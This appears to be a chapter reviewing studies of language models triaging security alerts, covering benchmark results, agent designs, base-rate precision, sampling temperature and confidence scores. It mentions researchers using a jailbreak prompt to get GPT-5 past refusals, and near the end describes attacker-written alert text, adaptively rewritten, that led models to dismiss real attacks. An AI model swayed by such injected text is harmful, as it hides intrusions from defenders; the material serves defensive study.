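### Judging evidence that someone else selected

The best published scores come from a test that supplied the model with the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called SIABench, part of which covers alert triage. That part has 135 alerts, each with a recording of network traffic cut to about 10,000 packets. The model examines the recording with standard analysis tools and decides whether the alert is real.

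| Model | Attacks missed (of 55) | False alarms judged real (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 (5%) | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 (2%) | 7 (9%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 (7%) | 12 (15%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 (15%) | 34 (43%) |

The alerts come from two older datasets. GPT-5 correctly judged 98% of the 100 alerts from the first and 97.1% of the 35 from the second. The second set contains only five attacks, and each of the four models caught four of them. With so few attacks, the true recall could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

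GPT-5 raised no false alarms on 80 harmless alerts, but its true false-positive rate could still be almost 4%. If one alert in 1,000 were a real attack, that rate would mean a precision of only 2% to 3%. A test needs thousands of harmless alerts to show whether a model would be precise enough for a SOC.

The supplied recording also makes the task easier, because the researchers had already picked out the relevant few minutes. A SOC analyst has to find them among days of logs from many machines. In the larger set, the harmless and malicious traffic came from separate recordings, so a model could probably answer correctly by checking whether the file contained any attack.

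The same models did worse on longer investigations. Jajodia and colleagues also gave them 25 incidents with several questions each, such as how the attacker got in and what they took. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, answered 82% of the questions in an average incident but got every question right in only eight of the 25. Refusals were a problem, as in the scam-call test. GPT-5 triggered policy errors on some tasks, and the researchers had to use a jailbreak prompt to make it finish.

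### When the model has to find the evidence

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH to test how a model investigates an alert as well as what it decides. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network through a SIEM and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. The model received one alert at a time. It could look up other alerts by rule, machine or time, search for events involving a given user or address, count alerts, and look for unusual spikes.

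The model was GPT-4.1 throughout, and the researchers compared five common ways of organising its work. In Direct-Prompt, the model makes up to three searches and answers in one pass. In ReAct, it makes up to five, choosing each one after it has read the last result. Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict. In Self-Refine, the model investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision. In Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), it writes questions that would test its decision, answers them, and then revises. The published scores imply these totals:

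| Approach | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 (40.4%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Self-Refine | 115 (51.1%) | 65 (6.4%) |
| ReAct | 116 (51.6%) | 15 (1.5%) |
| Self-Consistency | 122 (54.2%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| CoVe | 158 (70.2%) | 69 (6.8%) |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks and used the least text per alert. CoVe used more than six times as much text and missed far more attacks. Majority voting didn't help either, perhaps because three runs of the same method tend to fail on the same alerts.

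Most of the missed attacks could have been caught. The five approaches used the same model and search tools, and 199 of the 225 attack alerts were each caught by at least one of them. The differences between approaches therefore came largely from how each one gathered and weighed evidence.

A search can come back empty because nothing happened, or because the model searched the wrong hour or machine or used too narrow a term. In either case, GPT-4.1 tended to treat the empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless. Under ReAct, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches had returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one had. Under Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. For harmless alerts, an empty search changed the dismissal rate by less than three percentage points, because the model dismissed nearly all of them regardless.

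Across the five approaches, the model dismissed 1,148 alerts without finding any records, and 211 of those dismissals (18.4%) were wrong. Attacks made up almost the same share of the whole sample, 18.0%, so these dismissals were about as reliable as dismissing alerts at random. In a real SOC, where attacks are much rarer, dismissing alerts this way would look safe because few of the dismissed alerts would be attacks.

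Empty searches are linked to missed attacks but may not cause them, because some attacks may leave fewer traces, which would also make them harder to recognise. But Tsegai and colleagues have some evidence that the search itself contributed to the misses. When Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records about an attack, they escalated it almost equally often (72.4% and 69.7%). ReAct did worse overall partly because it ended up with no records more often.

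Asking the model to check its own work made the results worse under both review methods, Self-Refine and CoVe. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. CoVe changed 157, correcting 25 errors and introducing 132. Self-Refine mostly escalated harmless alerts that it had correctly dismissed, and its false positives rose from 8 to 65. CoVe mostly reversed correct escalations, so the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model had retrieved nothing new and had reinterpreted the evidence it already had.

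**Effort before a dismissal.** A model should search more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, because people may never look at a dismissed alert again. In four of the five approaches, the model searched less thoroughly before dismissing. ReAct, for example, made an average of 0.92 successful searches before dismissing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

### AIDA

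Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system, AIDA, to correct these faults. It divides the work among four components:

- The Strategist, a language model, decides what to search for and proposes a verdict.
- The Executor, an ordinary program, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
- The Adversary, another call to the model, looks for weaknesses in the proposal. It sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning.
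- The Judge, a further call, decides or asks for another round of searching. It may dismiss an alert only if the evidence shows a harmless explanation or the investigation was complete enough.

One alert concerned a successful login to a mail server. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account within three minutes and proposed escalating the alert with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that an email program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

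AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and its precision implies 12 false alarms. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the 18.0% that were real attacks. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents. At the Illinois centre, which received at least 24,000 alerts a day, the cost would be $2,600 a day or more.

The debate between the components can't explain why AIDA missed so few attacks. With GPT-4.1, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time changing a mistaken escalation to a dismissal, so it never caught an attack that the Strategist had missed. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50, as many as the full system, but it raised five false alarms and the full system raised one. The fall in missed attacks must therefore come from the Strategist's investigation. The Strategist is instructed to treat a wrong dismissal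 as worse than a wrong escalation, and not to take an unsuccessful search as proof that an alert is benign. Instructions like these may account for much of the improvement, and they would be easy to add to a simpler system.

The sample also suits AIDA in some ways. Two kinds of reconnaissance account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts, with 126 from guessing directory names on a web server and 94 from scanning a WordPress site for weaknesses. AIDA missed three of these 220 alerts but four of the other five, including one of the two raised when the attacker gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to support a conclusion, but a SOC would care much more about an intruder with administrator rights than about a scan.

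Two detection rules for web server errors also raised 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line filter that escalated alerts from those two rules and dismissed everything else would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, better than AIDA on both measures. The filter would be useless on a network where broken links set off the same rules, but its performance here shows how little variety there was in the alerts. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days.

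Tsegai and colleagues answered some of these doubts with a second test. They ran AIDA, with its instructions unchanged, on 337 alerts from another recorded attack that included password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. In the case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once and found nothing except the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge then accepted that incomplete evidence. AIDA's performance also depends heavily on the choice of model. In the smaller test, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model did as well as GPT-4.1, but Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of the 54 attack alerts.

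### The same error rates with rarer attacks

Attacks made up 18% of the main sample, far more than a SOC would see. Suppose that AIDA's error rates stayed the same but only one alert in 1,000 was a real attack. Recall is 218 out of 225, or 96.9%, and the false-positive rate is 12 out of 1,022, or 1.17%. The precision formula then gives

precision = (0.001 × 0.969) / (0.001 × 0.969 + 0.999 × 0.0117) ≈ 0.08

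If 100 out of 100,000 alerts were real attacks, AIDA would escalate 97 of them along with about 1,170 harmless alerts, and its precision would fall from about 95% to about 8%. Direct-Prompt would escalate only about 60 of the attacks, but with roughly 100 false alarms, its precision would be close to 40%.

These estimates are rough because twelve false alarms are too few to establish a false-positive rate precisely, and Direct-Prompt's single false alarm is even weaker evidence. The rates from AIDA's second test would give a precision of about 13%. A precision of 8% could still be useful, because analysts would open fewer than 1,300 of 100,000 alerts and miss only about three attacks. Whether they could keep up depends on the size of the team. At the Illinois centre, a false-positive rate of 1.17% would mean at least 280 false alarms a day for a team of nine.

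### Dismissed alerts and lost attacks

A model can dismiss most of an attack's alerts without hiding the attack from analysts, as the Illinois intrusion with its 1,000 alerts showed. Canale therefore counted both dismissed alerts and lost attacks. In his simulated company, software merged weak signals into alerts, and a language model then judged each alert. Over a day and a half, 39 attacks produced at least one alert, and for 59 alerts the model's input included an event from an attack.

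| Triage of the merged alerts | False positives per day | Attack alerts dismissed | Attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 (53%) | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 (36%) | 12 of 39 (31%) |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 (39%) | 9 of 39 (23%) |

The models removed about 90% of the false positives, but they also hid between 31% and 44% of the detected attacks from analysts. No answer cited an event that the model hadn't seen, so invented evidence did not cause these misses. When flash-lite lacked the tables that link people to their devices and jobs, the share of all attacks that still reached analysts fell from 30% to 21%.

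Search tools helped Canale's model miss fewer attacks, although extra searching hadn't helped in ALERT-BENCH. This may be because Canale's model started with up to 25 events related to the alert, so it still had evidence to use when a search found nothing. The tools also made the model escalate more harmless alerts.

The number of attack alerts a model dismisses can differ widely from the number of attacks it misses. When Canale limited in advance which alerts the model could dismiss, Gemini 4 still dismissed 109 alerts that showed attack events. It missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict, because each had another alert that reached the analysts. On three new simulated companies, it missed four attacks.

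All 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH belonged to one campaign, and even CoVe escalated 67 of them. An analyst who followed up any of those 67 could have found the intruder, so the attack might have been caught despite a false-negative rate of 70% per alert. But an intruder who does no noisy scanning may set off only one alert, and if that alert is wrongly dismissed, the whole attack is missed.

Training a model specially for triage can increase the number of wrong dismissals. Canale first trained a small open model on labelled alerts and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model earns points for its answers. For the verdict, it gained 1 point for dismissing a harmless alert and 0 for sending one to review. It lost 1 point for dismissing an attack and gained 0.5 for sending one to review. If *p* is the probability that an alert is an attack, the expected scores are:

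dismiss: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

send to review: 0.5*p*

Dismissing an alert scores higher whenever *p*, the probability that it is an attack, is below 0.4. By this measure, a model that estimated a 39% chance of an attack would do better to dismiss the alert. If a missed attack is 100 times as harmful to an organisation as an unnecessary review, the organisation would want a threshold of about 1%.

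Canale tested the trained model on types of attack left out of its training. It wrongly dismissed 36% of those attack alerts before reinforcement learning and between 43% and 86% after it, depending on the run. A second pass of ordinary training on the labelled alerts lowered the figure to 13%. He suspects that the scoring caused the increase but couldn't test this directly, because the model gave the same confidence for every answer.

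### Why the results differ so much

The share of threats missed ranges from zero to 70% across these studies, but they did not measure the same thing.

| Study | What the model received | Attacks in the test | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues, five approaches | One alert and search tools | 225 of 1,247 alerts, from one campaign | 40–70% of alerts |
| Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA | The same | The same | 3% of alerts |
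| Canale, model judging every alert | A merged alert, up to 25 events and background | 39 simulated attacks | 31–44% of attacks |
| Jajodia and colleagues, GPT-5 | An alert and a short traffic recording | 55 of 135 alerts | 5% of alerts |
| Eilertsen and colleagues, with searches | A vague alert and 30 minutes of logs | One attack, repeated | 0–4% of runs |

The main difference is probably how much of the search the researchers had already done. Jajodia and colleagues supplied the relevant recording, and Eilertsen and colleagues supplied the right half hour and a list of useful queries. In ALERT-BENCH, the model had to search four days of records itself, and it missed many more attacks. A high score on evidence that someone else selected is therefore best read as an upper limit on how well the model would do alone.

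The verdicts a model can choose from also matter. Eilertsen and colleagues allowed "uncertain", which gave the models a safe answer when they had little evidence. ALERT-BENCH required models to either escalate or dismiss, and GPT-4.1 usually dismissed when it had found nothing. With a third option, some of the threats it missed might have gone to a person.

The studies also used different models, and GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4.1. No study ran one model through all the tests, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the task. ALERT-BENCH comes closest to what a tier 1 analyst does, because the search is part of the test, but its attack alerts lack variety. Canale's alerts are more varied, but they come from a simulation in which every system keeps complete logs. An organisation that wants to know its own error rate has to test the model on its own alerts.

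### Text that attackers write

Attackers write some of the text a triage model reads. They can often choose a file's name, the text of a command or the reason given for an access request, and the alert includes these alongside facts the system recorded. Unlike a keyword rule, which only matches text, a language model interprets it and may treat the attacker's claims as true.

In Canale's simulation, fixed text that tried to give the model instructions hardly ever worked, causing one wrong dismissal by flash-lite and none by Gemini 4. An automated attacker that saw each verdict and rewrote its text did much better, mostly by making the activity sound like legitimate work. Flash-lite dismissed 19 of the 46 attacks in this test without any such text. Of the other 27, it dismissed 22% after the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 dismissed 4 of 28 attacks without it and 17% of the other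 24 after one attempt. Three more attempts did not raise that figure.

Real intruders usually can't see the verdict, so the figure for eight attempts probably overstates the danger. The first-attempt figures are more relevant, and on those both models did worse than they had without the added text. Canale had told the models to treat every field as untrusted data, but that instruction gives little protection against a false statement that looks like ordinary data. Checking each innocent explanation against a source the intruder can't edit is more reliable. For example, if a command appears to belong to approved maintenance, the organisation's change records should show the approval.

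## Sampling temperature and whether the verdict repeats

An LLM classifier can return different verdicts on identical input. In the test by Eilertsen and colleagues, Gemma gave all three possible verdicts over its 100 searches of the same attack, and two runs picked at random would disagree about 32% of the time. Some of this variation comes from how the model chooses its words, which developers can partly control through a setting called temperature.

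### How temperature works

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

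where the sum runs over all tokens. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, so the top token gets nearly all the probability. A high temperature narrows them and gives other tokens more of a chance. The formula fails at *T* = 0, since it would divide by zero, so software handles that setting separately and always takes the token with the highest score. According to Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025), in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, most providers allow values from 0 to 2, while Claude models stop at 1.

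Suppose that a classifier must answer "threat" or "benign", that "threat" scores one point higher, and that no other token has a realistic chance. The formula then reduces to

*p*(threat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1 / *T*))

If each run says "threat" with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*):

| Temperature | Runs that say "threat" | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
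| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 1.3% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

How often the verdict repeats depends only on the ratio of the score gap to the temperature. With a gap of five points, a classifier at temperature 1 would return "threat" 99.3% of the time, as often as in the third row. With a gap of 0.2 points, 39% of pairs would still have different verdicts even at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature therefore affects borderline cases much more than clear ones.

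Many services offer a second setting, top_p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens. At a top_p of 0.2, the software considers only the tokens that together make up the top 20% of the probability. Nowak and colleagues point out that changing temperature and top_p together can be redundant, because both act on the same probabilities.

### Consistency is not accuracy

If the message in the example is actually harmless, the classifier is wrong 73% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature to 0 removes occasional errors on items where the model is more likely to give the right answer, but it makes the model wrong every time on items where the wrong answer is more likely.

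The overall effect depends on how many items lean towards each verdict. If the model leans towards "threat" on 60 of 100 real threats and towards "benign" on the other 40, all with a gap of one point, it would catch about 55 in an average run at temperature 1 and 60 at temperature 0. With the numbers reversed, it would catch about 45 at temperature 1 and 40 at temperature 0. At temperature 0 the model misses the same threats in every run, while at temperature 1 it may catch a threat on a later run that it missed earlier.

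Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured how far consistency and accuracy can diverge. They gave open models a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and asked each question ten times at each of three temperatures. An answer counted as consistent if the model chose it at least nine times out of ten. The table shows the change between a temperature of 0.3 and one of 1.0, with every percentage taken over all questions:

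| Model | Consistent answers | Consistently wrong answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% → 34% | 33% → 10% | 48.5% → 46.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% → 50% | 22% → 7% | 64.5% → 61.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 99% → 98% | 29% → 29% | 70.0% → 67.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% → 94% | 18% → 16% | 80.5% → 80.5% |

At the lower temperature, nearly half of DeepSeek's consistent answers were wrong. Mixtral was slightly more consistent than Llama 3.3 70B but about ten points less accurate, so choosing between the two by consistency would have meant picking the worse model.

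Average accuracy can also stay almost the same while a model's answers become much less consistent. Between the two temperatures, the average accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell by only three points, but the share of questions it answered consistently fell from 79% to 50%. The model got a similar number of questions wrong each time, but not the same ones. An organisation that tracked only its classifier's overall error rate could miss that many individual verdicts were close to random.

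The larger models were much more consistent than the small ones, and models trained to follow instructions were usually more consistent than their untuned versions. At temperature 1, the untuned Llama 3 8B answered only 11% of questions consistently. These differences matter to organisations that run a small model on their own computers to keep sensitive messages or logs in-house. The models answered with a single letter, so the test provides little evidence about models that reason at length first.

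### Measurements on classification tasks

Nowak and colleagues tested temperature on two tasks closer to flagging messages. Models classified software release notes by how innovative each update was, and judged the originality of suggestions in product reviews. Each model classified the texts three times at each temperature, and the researchers calculated a consistency rate across the three runs.

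Mistral Large's consistency rate fell from 0.973 to 0.828 on the release notes and from 0.911 to 0.611 on the reviews as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5. The Claude models also became noticeably less consistent. GPT-4.1 hardly changed on the release notes, with rates of 0.970 at temperature 0 and 0.968 at 1.5. Higher temperatures did not improve performance. GPT-4.1's F1 score was 0.657 at temperature 0 and between 0.636 and 0.650 at the higher settings.

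At a temperature of 2, the models' answers often strayed so far from the required format that the researchers couldn't identify a label, and they excluded those results. A live security system has to handle every item. If its software treats an unreadable answer as "no threat", a formatting failure on a real threat becomes a false negative, just as a refusal does.

*LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a temperature test closer to security. The paper studies trust evaluation, which estimates how far one member of a network should trust another. Companies use it to detect fraud, among other things. The test used the hardest of the paper's tasks, in which a model reads a small network of trust ratings and works out the possible range of trust between two members. Each model answered every question five times at each temperature. The inconsistency rate was the share of questions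 on which the five answers were not all the same.

Lower temperatures produced more consistent answers, but Wang and colleagues found no clear link between temperature and accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the most accurate models, also gave the most stable answers. These results and those of Nowak and colleagues suggest that lowering the temperature makes a classifier more predictable but does little to improve its accuracy.

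Consistency figures from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the number of runs. If a classifier labels the same input a threat in 73% of runs, two runs will differ 39% of the time. The chance of at least one disagreement rises to 59% with three runs and 79% with five. A published figure therefore means little without the number of runs and the rule for counting agreement.

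### Why temperature 0 can still give different verdicts

Even at temperature 0, a model may not always return the same answer to the same input, because its scores can vary slightly from one request to the next.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most decimal numbers approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A language model performs billions of such operations to produce one score. If the order never changed, the rounding errors would be identical each time and the answer would repeat.

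But the order does change, because a shared server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. The batch size can affect how the software splits up its sums, so the same alert may get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times of day. In a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token to a few of its many sub-networks, a tiny difference can also send a token to a different sub-network. Some designs limit how many tokens each sub-network accepts, so in those models other customers' text can affect the routing too.

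These differences are far too small to overturn a score gap of one point, so they change a one-word verdict only if the two answers are almost tied. A longer answer, however, has many tokens and therefore many chances for a near-tie.

A language model can give different results on repeated runs even at temperature 0. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a study of cultural values in language models, describes an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. After the company switched to code whose results don't depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical. The experiment compared whole texts, so different completions need not mean different conclusions. According to *GYROval*, settings that enforce identical results slow a server by about a third, and commercial services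 don't currently guarantee them. The study also quotes Anthropic's documentation, which warns that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic".

A change to the model itself can have a much larger effect. Nowak and colleagues warn that providers may modify or withdraw a commercial model, and they advise researchers to record the exact version. Tsegai and colleagues, for example, specify the 14 April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. A security team can also save a few hundred past alerts or messages and run them through the classifier every week. If many more verdicts change than usual, the model or the service has probably changed, and the team's measured error rates may no longer apply.

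How much verdicts vary at temperature 0 seems to depend heavily on the task. Canale repeated a triage run at that setting and got the same verdict on all 169 alerts. With a sample of that size, the true share of verdicts that change could be anywhere from zero to 1.8%. At the Illinois centre, which receives at least 24,000 alerts a day, a 1.8% rate would mean more than 400 changed verdicts daily.

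In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) found far more variation on graduate economics problems. He gave 38 models 60 problems, each in four versions, and ran every version five times at temperature 0. His consistency score is 1 if the answer never changes and falls by 0.2 for each change. The averages ranged from 0.86 to 0.88, which is equivalent to 0.6 to 0.7 changes in five runs. The format probably explains much of the difference from Canale's result. The economics problems required a long derivation and an exact answer, while a triage model chooses between a few fixed verdicts. An investigation with several steps may behave more like the economics problems.

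### Models that reason or search before answering

A reasoning model writes a long working text before its answer, and the verdict depends on that text. If each token had a one in 1,000 chance of coming out differently from the previous run, a one-word answer would almost always repeat, but a 500-token working text would change somewhere 39% of the time:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

Once one token differs, the model generates every later token from a different text. In many cases it still reaches the same verdict in other words. On a borderline alert, though, calling a login "unusual" instead of "new" early in the response may change the verdict.

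Canale notes that Gemini 4, which he used with reasoning, is not deterministic at temperature 0. While he was preparing his test of misleading text written by attackers, the model dismissed one of the target attacks when it scored the alert again, before the simulated attacker had added anything. A single run would not have shown whether the model caught that attack reliably or by chance.

Models that search for evidence can also vary in what they search for. If one run searches for a username and another for an IP address, they may find different records and reach different verdicts, even if the model always judges the same records the same way. In the ALERT-BENCH test, GPT-4.1 tended to dismiss alerts when its searches found nothing, so a small change in the first search could determine whether an attack reached an analyst.

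Developers can't always adjust the temperature of reasoning models. OpenAI's first ones, the o1 models of 2024, ran at a fixed temperature of 1. Policies differ between providers and change with new versions, so a developer has to check the documentation for the exact model. A service might also accept the setting without applying it. To test for this, a developer can ask the model for a random first name 20 times at the lowest setting and 20 times at the highest. If the names vary equally at both settings, the setting probably has no effect. The developer must then measure how often verdicts change and design the system to allow for it.

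### Disagreement as a warning sign

Repeated runs can reveal borderline cases. If a classifier flags a message as a threat in five runs out of ten, a person should probably read it. Ten identical verdicts show that the model is consistent, but the verdict may still be wrong.

Consistent answers seem more likely to be correct at higher temperatures. In the test by Pinhanez and colleagues, 73% of the consistent answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct were correct at a temperature of 0.3. At 1.0 the model gave fewer consistent answers, but 86% of them were correct. An answer that stays the same despite more randomness probably has a larger score gap, and the model is more often right when the gap is large. A developer who wants to find doubtful cases should therefore repeat the runs at a temperature well above 0, where the answers to those cases are more likely to vary.

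ALERT-BENCH gives an idea of how useful disagreement could be in a SOC. The overlaps that Tsegai and colleagues counted between the verdicts of their five approaches imply these totals:

| Verdicts of the five approaches | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts | Share that were attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All escalated | 32 | 0 | 100% |
| Divided | 167 | 143 | 54% |
| All dismissed | 26 | 879 | 3% |

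More than half of the alerts with divided verdicts were attacks. If a security operations center had sent analysts every alert that at least one approach escalated, it would have caught 88% of the attack alerts, compared with 60% for the best single approach.

A rule that escalates an alert whenever any of the five approaches does would have flagged 14% of the harmless alerts. At that rate, a centre with 24,000 alerts a day would have more than 3,000 false alarms. If one alert in 1,000 were a real attack, the rule's precision would be about 0.6%. Because the five approaches differed in method, repeated runs of a single approach would probably disagree less, so they would raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer extra attacks.

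### Majority voting

Some systems run a classifier several times and take the most common verdict. If each run is correct with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that at least two of three are correct is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

Taking the majority verdict from three runs raises accuracy from 73% to 82% on an item the model usually gets right, but lowers it from 40% to 35% on one it usually gets wrong. More runs strengthen both effects, and with five the figures are 88% and 32%.

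Voting across repeated runs has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. For a one-word verdict, the majority answer over a very large number of runs is the one with the higher score, and a single run at temperature 0 returns that answer with far less computation. Voting can help more if the model reasons first, because several lines of reasoning may lead to the same correct answer while the single most likely text goes wrong. Even then, it only helps on items that the model usually gets right.

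In ALERT-BENCH, voting across three ReAct runs at a temperature of 0.7 missed more of the attack alerts (54.2%) than a single Direct-Prompt pass at 0.2 (40.4%), which used less than a fifth as many tokens.

The fairest comparison for the vote is a single ReAct run at temperature 0.2, because it uses the same method. That run caught 109 attack alerts and escalated 15 harmless ones, while the vote caught 103 and escalated 3. Both kinds of escalation fell, as the formula predicts for a model that tends to dismiss alerts. If most runs dismiss an alert, they outvote a single run that found the right evidence. The comparison can't prove that this happened, because the temperature also changed, and a difference of six attack alerts could be chance.

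A majority vote is also an odd rule for security work, because it gives missed threats and false alarms equal weight. A system could instead escalate an item if any of three runs flags it. For a threat that the model catches 40% of the time, this raises the chance of catching it to 78%, where a majority vote would lower it to 35%. For harmless items, a false-positive rate of 1% per run could rise to almost 3%. This is worthwhile if a missed threat does far more harm than an unnecessary review and if reviewers have time for the extra flags. They often won't have time, because real threats are so rare on most message services that most of the extra flags would be false.

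### What repetition cannot detect

Repeated runs expose errors that come from chance, but not errors that come from the input or the instructions, since these are the same every time.

Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage to half the versions of his economics problems. The models' accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, but their average consistency barely changed. Reasoning models became slightly less consistent, by 0.015 on his scale. The five models without a reasoning mode became slightly more consistent while getting more problems wrong, so they were repeating the same wrong answer. The differences are small, and economics problems are very different from security alerts. But a false explanation that an attacker writes into an alert is also a misleading passage, and a unanimous vote would not reveal that it had misled the model.

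Extra runs are therefore more informative if each one changes something that shouldn't matter. A developer can list "benign" as the first answer in half of the runs, or reword the policy without changing its meaning. If the verdict changes with the order or the wording, it is weak evidence about the message. Language models are sensitive to such changes. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 picked the option in one position up to 92% of the time.

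In a comparison of the two methods at equal cost, varying the order of the options as well as repeating the question gave modest gains. GPT-4 agreed with human judges 60.9% of the time with six plain repeats, and 62.5% with three repeats and varied option order. ChatGPT's agreement rose from 55.6% to 58.7%.

### Measuring error rates at temperature 0

Many researchers test models at temperature 0 so that others can reproduce their results. Didenko and colleagues quote a warning against this from Miller, who writes about the statistics of model testing. A lower temperature removes the randomness within each question, but it can increase the differences between questions, which extra runs can't reduce. It can also bias the score. In Miller's example of a true/false test, moving from temperature 1 to 0 raises the variance from 1/12 to 1/4 and can shift the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

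A simple model reproduces both results. Suppose that, at temperature 1, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. These chances have a variance of 1/12. The random choice of each answer adds 1/6 on average, for a total of 1/4. Averaging many runs removes the 1/6 and leaves the 1/12. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The variance between questions is then 1/4, and repeating the test doesn't reduce it, because every run gives the same answers.

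In a test with 225 attack alerts, the measured recall would then have a standard error of 3.3 percentage points at temperature 0 and 1.9 points with many runs at temperature 1. The reduction is probably smaller for real alerts, because a model gives the same verdict on clear cases at any temperature.

The bias arises in the same way. If the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly across questions from 1/3 to 1, the average chance is 2/3. But the chance is above one half for three quarters of the questions, so the model scores 3/4 at temperature 0.

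Miller's argument is sound for researchers who want to know how well a model understands a subject, but it applies less to an organisation that wants the error rate of a system already in use. If that system runs at temperature 0, the correct figure is 3/4, not 2/3. The organisation should test at the temperature it uses and reduce the uncertainty by adding more alerts or messages, which helps at any temperature and also covers more kinds of threat.

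If a test includes repeated runs, the analysis has to group them by threat. Runs on the same threat tend to succeed or fail together, so ten runs on each of 50 threats don't give 500 independent results. Didenko and colleagues report that Miller recommends averaging the runs for each question, then calculating the error margin from those averages. Pooling all the answers can make an estimate look much more precise than it is.

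### Which setting suits which purpose

For routine triage with one run per item, a temperature at or near 0 usually works best. Nowak and colleagues recommend 0.5 or lower for tasks that need a strict format or reproducible results. At a low temperature, the model treats identical alerts alike and gives fewer unreadable answers, and none of the classification tests above found that a higher temperature improved accuracy. A low temperature does not correct the model's consistent mistakes, so the organisation still has to sample dismissed items to find them.

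A temperature between about 0.7 and 1 works better for picking out borderline items, with each item run at least three times and divided verdicts sent to a person. Running every item several times multiplies the cost, so a team could reserve this for items where a wrong dismissal would do the most harm, such as a message that names a school or an alert about an administrator's account. The team should measure how many extra flags the rule produces before using it to send items to reviewers.

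Evaluators comparing models for general ability should average several runs at the models' normal temperature, as Miller recommends. To measure a particular system, they should copy its settings exactly, including the model version, the prompt and the number of votes, because a recall figure from a vote of three at temperature 0.7 does not describe a single run at temperature 0.

No setting guarantees that a verdict can be reproduced later, which matters if a student's parents challenge a flag or investigators ask why a SOC closed an alert. The system should store the full input, model version, settings and original answer for every verdict, because a new run months later would show only how the model behaves at that time.

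## Confidence scores and the choice of what a person sees

A verdict of "threat" or "benign" does not show how doubtful the case was, so many systems attach a confidence score to each verdict and use it to choose which items a person reads. Reviewers can treat a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the verdict is right only if the scores have been checked against what actually happened.

### Where the score comes from

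Developers can use a number that the model states, the probability of its verdict token, or the agreement between repeated runs.

A stated score is the easiest confidence score to get. The prompt asks for a number with the verdict, and for the message "I'm going to kill him" the model might answer "threat, 0.9". The model generates that number the same way as any other text, so it doesn't necessarily match how often the model is right.

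The verdict token's probability is the softmax output from which the software samples the verdict. Some services don't reveal it, and it can mislead if the model reasons before giving its verdict. If the model has just written three paragraphs arguing that a message is a threat, "threat" may have a probability of 99%, even though another run might have argued for "benign".

An agreement score is the share of repeated runs that give the same verdict, such as 0.7 when seven out of ten match. A mistake that the model repeats in every run therefore scores 1.

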